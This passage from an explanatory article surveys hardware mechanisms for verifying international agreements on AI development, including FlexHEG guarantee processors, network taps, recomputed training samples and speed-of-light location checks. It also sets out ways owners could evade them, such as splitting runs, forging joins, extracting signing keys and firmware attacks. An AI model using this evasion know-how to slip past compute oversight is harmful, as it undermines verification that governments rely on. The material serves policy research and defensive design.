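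| Taps on network links | The taps and the chips that analyse their recordings | A device on each link, and a route out for its data |
| Recomputing samples | A separate cluster that both sides accept | The transfer of code, data and saved weights to that cluster |

The last two rows are both checks from outside the chip, and a verifier could combine them.

**Certificates from existing accelerators** are the quickest to introduce, because they need only new software. Petrie and Aarne report that two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, are developing versions. In EQTY Lab's version, keys in the CPU and GPU sign a record of the software the machine loads first. They also sign a temporary key, which signs any code and data loaded later. An auditor who receives the full logs can check them against the signatures.

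These records can show what a machine did, but its owner can still run other work without recording it. They also have every weakness of the TEEs that produce them. Ansari expects simple versions based on commercial products soon, but thinks versions secure enough to withstand attacks by a state still need research. He bases this partly on a 2025 source reporting that NVIDIA's confidential mode did not support multiple GPUs. The mode now supports eight, but a large training run uses thousands.

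The software may be cheap, but fixing a flaw in the chips it runs on would be expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100 GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Petrie and Aarne think this design may be good enough for regulation within one country, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break it.

**FlexHEG** (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee) adds the guarantee processor mentioned earlier to an accelerator and encloses both in a protective case. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes using it as a trusted third party between states that would never agree on a human one.

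Counting the operations behind a model shows why the guarantee processors have to work together. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to B. B performs 1,000 more and sends the new result back, with a note that it took 3,000. If A simply adds this to its own total, it gets

2,000 + 3,000 = 5,000,

although the two performed only 3,000. In Petrie and Aarne's method, each guarantee processor therefore keeps a list with a separate count for every accelerator that contributed, and sends the list along with the data. When two lists meet, it keeps the higher count for each accelerator. A's list then contains 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the right total. For a million accelerators the list would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small beside the data they exchange.

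An owner could still try to split one large run into several small ones by bringing half-trained weights back in as "new" data. The guarantee processor could require an auditor's approval for outside data, or delay its use. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month delay, a model that needs 10²⁷ operations would take ten runs, and the nine delays between them would add 27 months.

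The case can protect the hardware in two ways. A tamper-evident case shows inspectors that somebody has opened it, which is enough to check past work. To guarantee future behaviour, the case has to respond by itself, for example by erasing keys or destroying the chip when a fine mesh of wires in its walls breaks. It must also let out up to 1,200 watts of heat from each chip, and nobody should be able to open it for repairs without the verifier noticing. If each accelerator had a 5% chance of needing a repair in a year, the chance that a case would need opening is

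1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%

for a case with eight accelerators, and about 98% for one with 72. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spares, so that the group can keep working after a few failures. They think a state could probably defeat even the best cases available today, though they cannot estimate what that would cost per device.

FlexHEG also creates new targets. To save time, each guarantee processor would encrypt everything it sends with one key and share that key with all its approved recipients. An attacker who broke into one recipient could read the traffic of every sender whose key that recipient held, and perhaps forge messages from those senders. Network switches that add up gradients would need guarantee processors too.

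The update system is an even more attractive target. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could stop working unless they receive an update about every three months, and that several states might have to approve each update. If three of five states had to sign, no state could impose a rule alone, but any three could eventually stop everyone's chips by refusing to sign.

Nobody has yet built the complete system. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an independent project would cost $10 million to $100 million, and their figures for its four main parts add up to very roughly 50 to 90 person-years. The system could reach data centres in two to four years if a modified network card fits easily into existing servers. Otherwise it would have to wait for new accelerators. They roughly guess that a 1% to 2% increase in a data centre's cost would be a significant burden in normal circumstances, or 20%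 if leaders strongly supported the scheme. These percentages are targets, because the hardware's actual cost can't be measured until it is built.

**Checks outside the chip** don't require the verifier to trust the accelerator at all. A network tap copies a random sample of the data that servers exchange, and trusted chips later check whether the sample fits the declared job. The tap has to sample because, at 100 gigabytes per second, copying everything would fill a 1-terabyte drive every ten seconds, or 8,640 drives a day. Taps between individual GPUs would reveal more, but Baker and colleagues consider them very difficult to install because those links are even faster and NVIDIA's designs are closed.

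Taps conflict with the link encryption that protects model weights. If the accelerators encrypt their traffic, the tap records only unreadable data, so the owner must either disclose some keys to chips it supervises or turn the encryption off. Even when the traffic is readable, proving from the recordings that a cluster ran only the declared program is an unsolved problem, according to Baker and colleagues.

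The verifier can also repeat parts of the work. During training, the owner saves the weights at regular intervals. The verifier picks some intervals at random, starts from the saved weights at the beginning of each, and checks that the same code and data lead to the saved weights at the end. If 5% of a run's 1,000 intervals were false, repeating 60 of them would find at least one with a probability of about

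1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%,

for 6% of the cost of the original training. But an owner could join two genuine runs together so that only the interval at the join is false. The same 60 checks would find it only 6% of the time, so the verifier also needs a cheap test for every interval, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights. Researchers have carried out only limited experiments with such tests. Honest results may differ slightly too, because GPUs do not always add numbers in the same order.

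The work has to take place somewhere both sides accept. In Baker and colleagues' version, the verifier supplies and guards the computers, while the owner controls what information leaves the room. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call such shared infrastructure "a tall order".

They prefer a simpler check, which limits the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast links inside it and a very slow one to the outside, enough to send text to users but too slow to share gradients. At 1 megabyte per second, for example, sending the gradients of a model with 10 billion weights, at two bytes each, would take

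20 billion / 1 million = 20,000 seconds,

or more than five and a half hours. Ansari is doubtful, because newer training methods exchange data far less often. One model, INTELLECT-1, trained on computers that synchronised only once every 38 minutes. The limit would therefore need regular review, but inspectors could check a cable much more easily than a chip's internal state.

### Where the two surveys disagree

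Baker et al. and Ansari both cover a wide range of mechanisms and conclude that no technical method is ready to verify a treaty, but they disagree about what to do first.

Ansari sorts 20 mechanisms by readiness and recommends investing in four: counters on the chip, proof of how a model was trained, flexHEG, and licences that the hardware enforces. He allows up to four years to develop them and four more for enough of the new hardware to be in use. He considers this urgent because only a few companies can make advanced chips, so governments can still insist on changes to chip designs. He thinks this influence could fade by about 2032, or 2036 on a more optimistic view.

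Baker and colleagues would rely less on the chips. They describe six layers of verification, each of which should eventually be able to detect a violation by itself:

- security features built into AI chips
- taps on network links
- sensors that measure, for example, power use, combined with recomputed samples
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- the work of intelligence agencies

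They agree that on-chip features could ultimately leave the smallest margin of error. But they expect the current and next generations of chips to contain flaws that nobody can repair, so they suggest starting with methods that need less preparation. The last three layers need no new hardware, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Ansari's survey is about hardware and leaves these layers out, though it includes physical inspections, which he considers ready now.

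The two also judge existing protections differently, partly because they assume different attackers. Ansari thinks signed firmware and similar features, which accelerators such as the H100 already have in some form, could in principle stop a company that wants to avoid reporting. Baker and colleagues consider attacks by determined states, and cite Intel's count of 55 flaws found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies.

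Ansari argues that, for states, hardware needs to reveal tampering but doesn't have to prevent all of it. Opening thousands of chips one by one would be too expensive, and inspectors could find the traces, as they do in nuclear arms control. This argument is convincing for attacks that use probes and microscopes, but less convincing for Fabricked, which needed only control of the server's software and firmware. An owner could repeat such an attack on every affected server without opening any. This supports Baker and colleagues' preference for separate checking hardware, at least until chip makers have a better security record.

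Ansari's timetable may be too slow for flexHEG, because he applies the same estimate to all four of his priorities. Scher and Thiergart thought one version could be designed and tested in under two years and then added to existing chips. But they wrote that in 2024, and Petrie and Aarne still described flexHEG as a research project in 2025. None of these estimates comes from experience with a finished system. Ansari's ratings are his own reading of published work. Baker and colleagues also interviewed 18 experts, but their paper has not been formally peer reviewed.

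### Is a small security device easier to trust?

A guarantee processor or network tap is itself new hardware, with its own firmware and connections. If new interfaces create weaknesses, adding such a device to every accelerator in a country could make security worse. Baker and colleagues warn that the device could also hide functions for spying or sabotage.

Supporters reply that people can check a small device much more thoroughly than a GPU. A guarantee processor does not have to compete on speed, so its designers can keep it simple and publish the design without giving away an accelerator's trade secrets. Inspectors could take random samples apart and compare the circuits with the published design. Petrie and Aarne also suggest using three processors from different manufacturers and accepting any result that at least two of them produce, so that one faulty or compromised processor could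 not falsify a result alone.

Software offers some support for this argument. According to Baker and colleagues, some of the programs that keep virtual machines apart have tens of thousands of lines of code, while Linux has millions. Researchers have proved mathematically that one small operating system, seL4, follows its specification.

But a server's management controller (BMC) is small too, and attackers have often broken into it. The C906 processor showed that flaws in a published design can remain until somebody tests it. A guarantee processor would also have to interpret what the accelerator is doing, and sit on a link that carries up to 100 gigabytes per second. Ansari notes that nobody has published how much this would slow the accelerator down.

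The reply is therefore strongest for a device that only observes and signs. If it has a flaw, the verifier may receive a false report, which another layer might expose. A device that can also switch accelerators off gives an attacker, or a hostile government, a way to stop a whole fleet. So it makes sense to begin with devices that can report but cannot interfere, and to add the power to stop chips only if an agreement needs it.

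### Checking where a chip is

Verifying a chip's location is much simpler than verifying a model's history. The US restricts exports of advanced AI chips, but Ansari notes that the controls themselves provide no way to verify who uses a chip after its sale, or to detect that it has passed through a third country. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the report of an August 2024 workshop, suggests that location checks could let honest owners show cheaply that they still have their chips.

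The usual proposal relies on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a nonce, and the chip signs it and sends it back. No signal travels faster than about 300,000 kilometres per second. If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip can therefore be at most

300,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,500 kilometres

away. A cheat can delay an answer and make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer. Several servers in different places narrow down the area. Ordinary internet connections add delays of their own, so the result is a region, not an address.

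Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough, costing less than $1 million over several years. He expects software versions in the near term because the H100 already has the necessary signing functions, but he thinks versions that resist serious tampering need more research.

The signing key is again the weak point. Scher and Thiergart explain that anyone who extracts it can answer the check from a permitted country while the chip runs elsewhere. The check also doesn't show what the chip is computing.

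Inspectors could instead visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart say this could begin immediately if the owner let the inspectors in. This approach takes more people and reveals more about the site, but it does not depend on a secret inside the chip.
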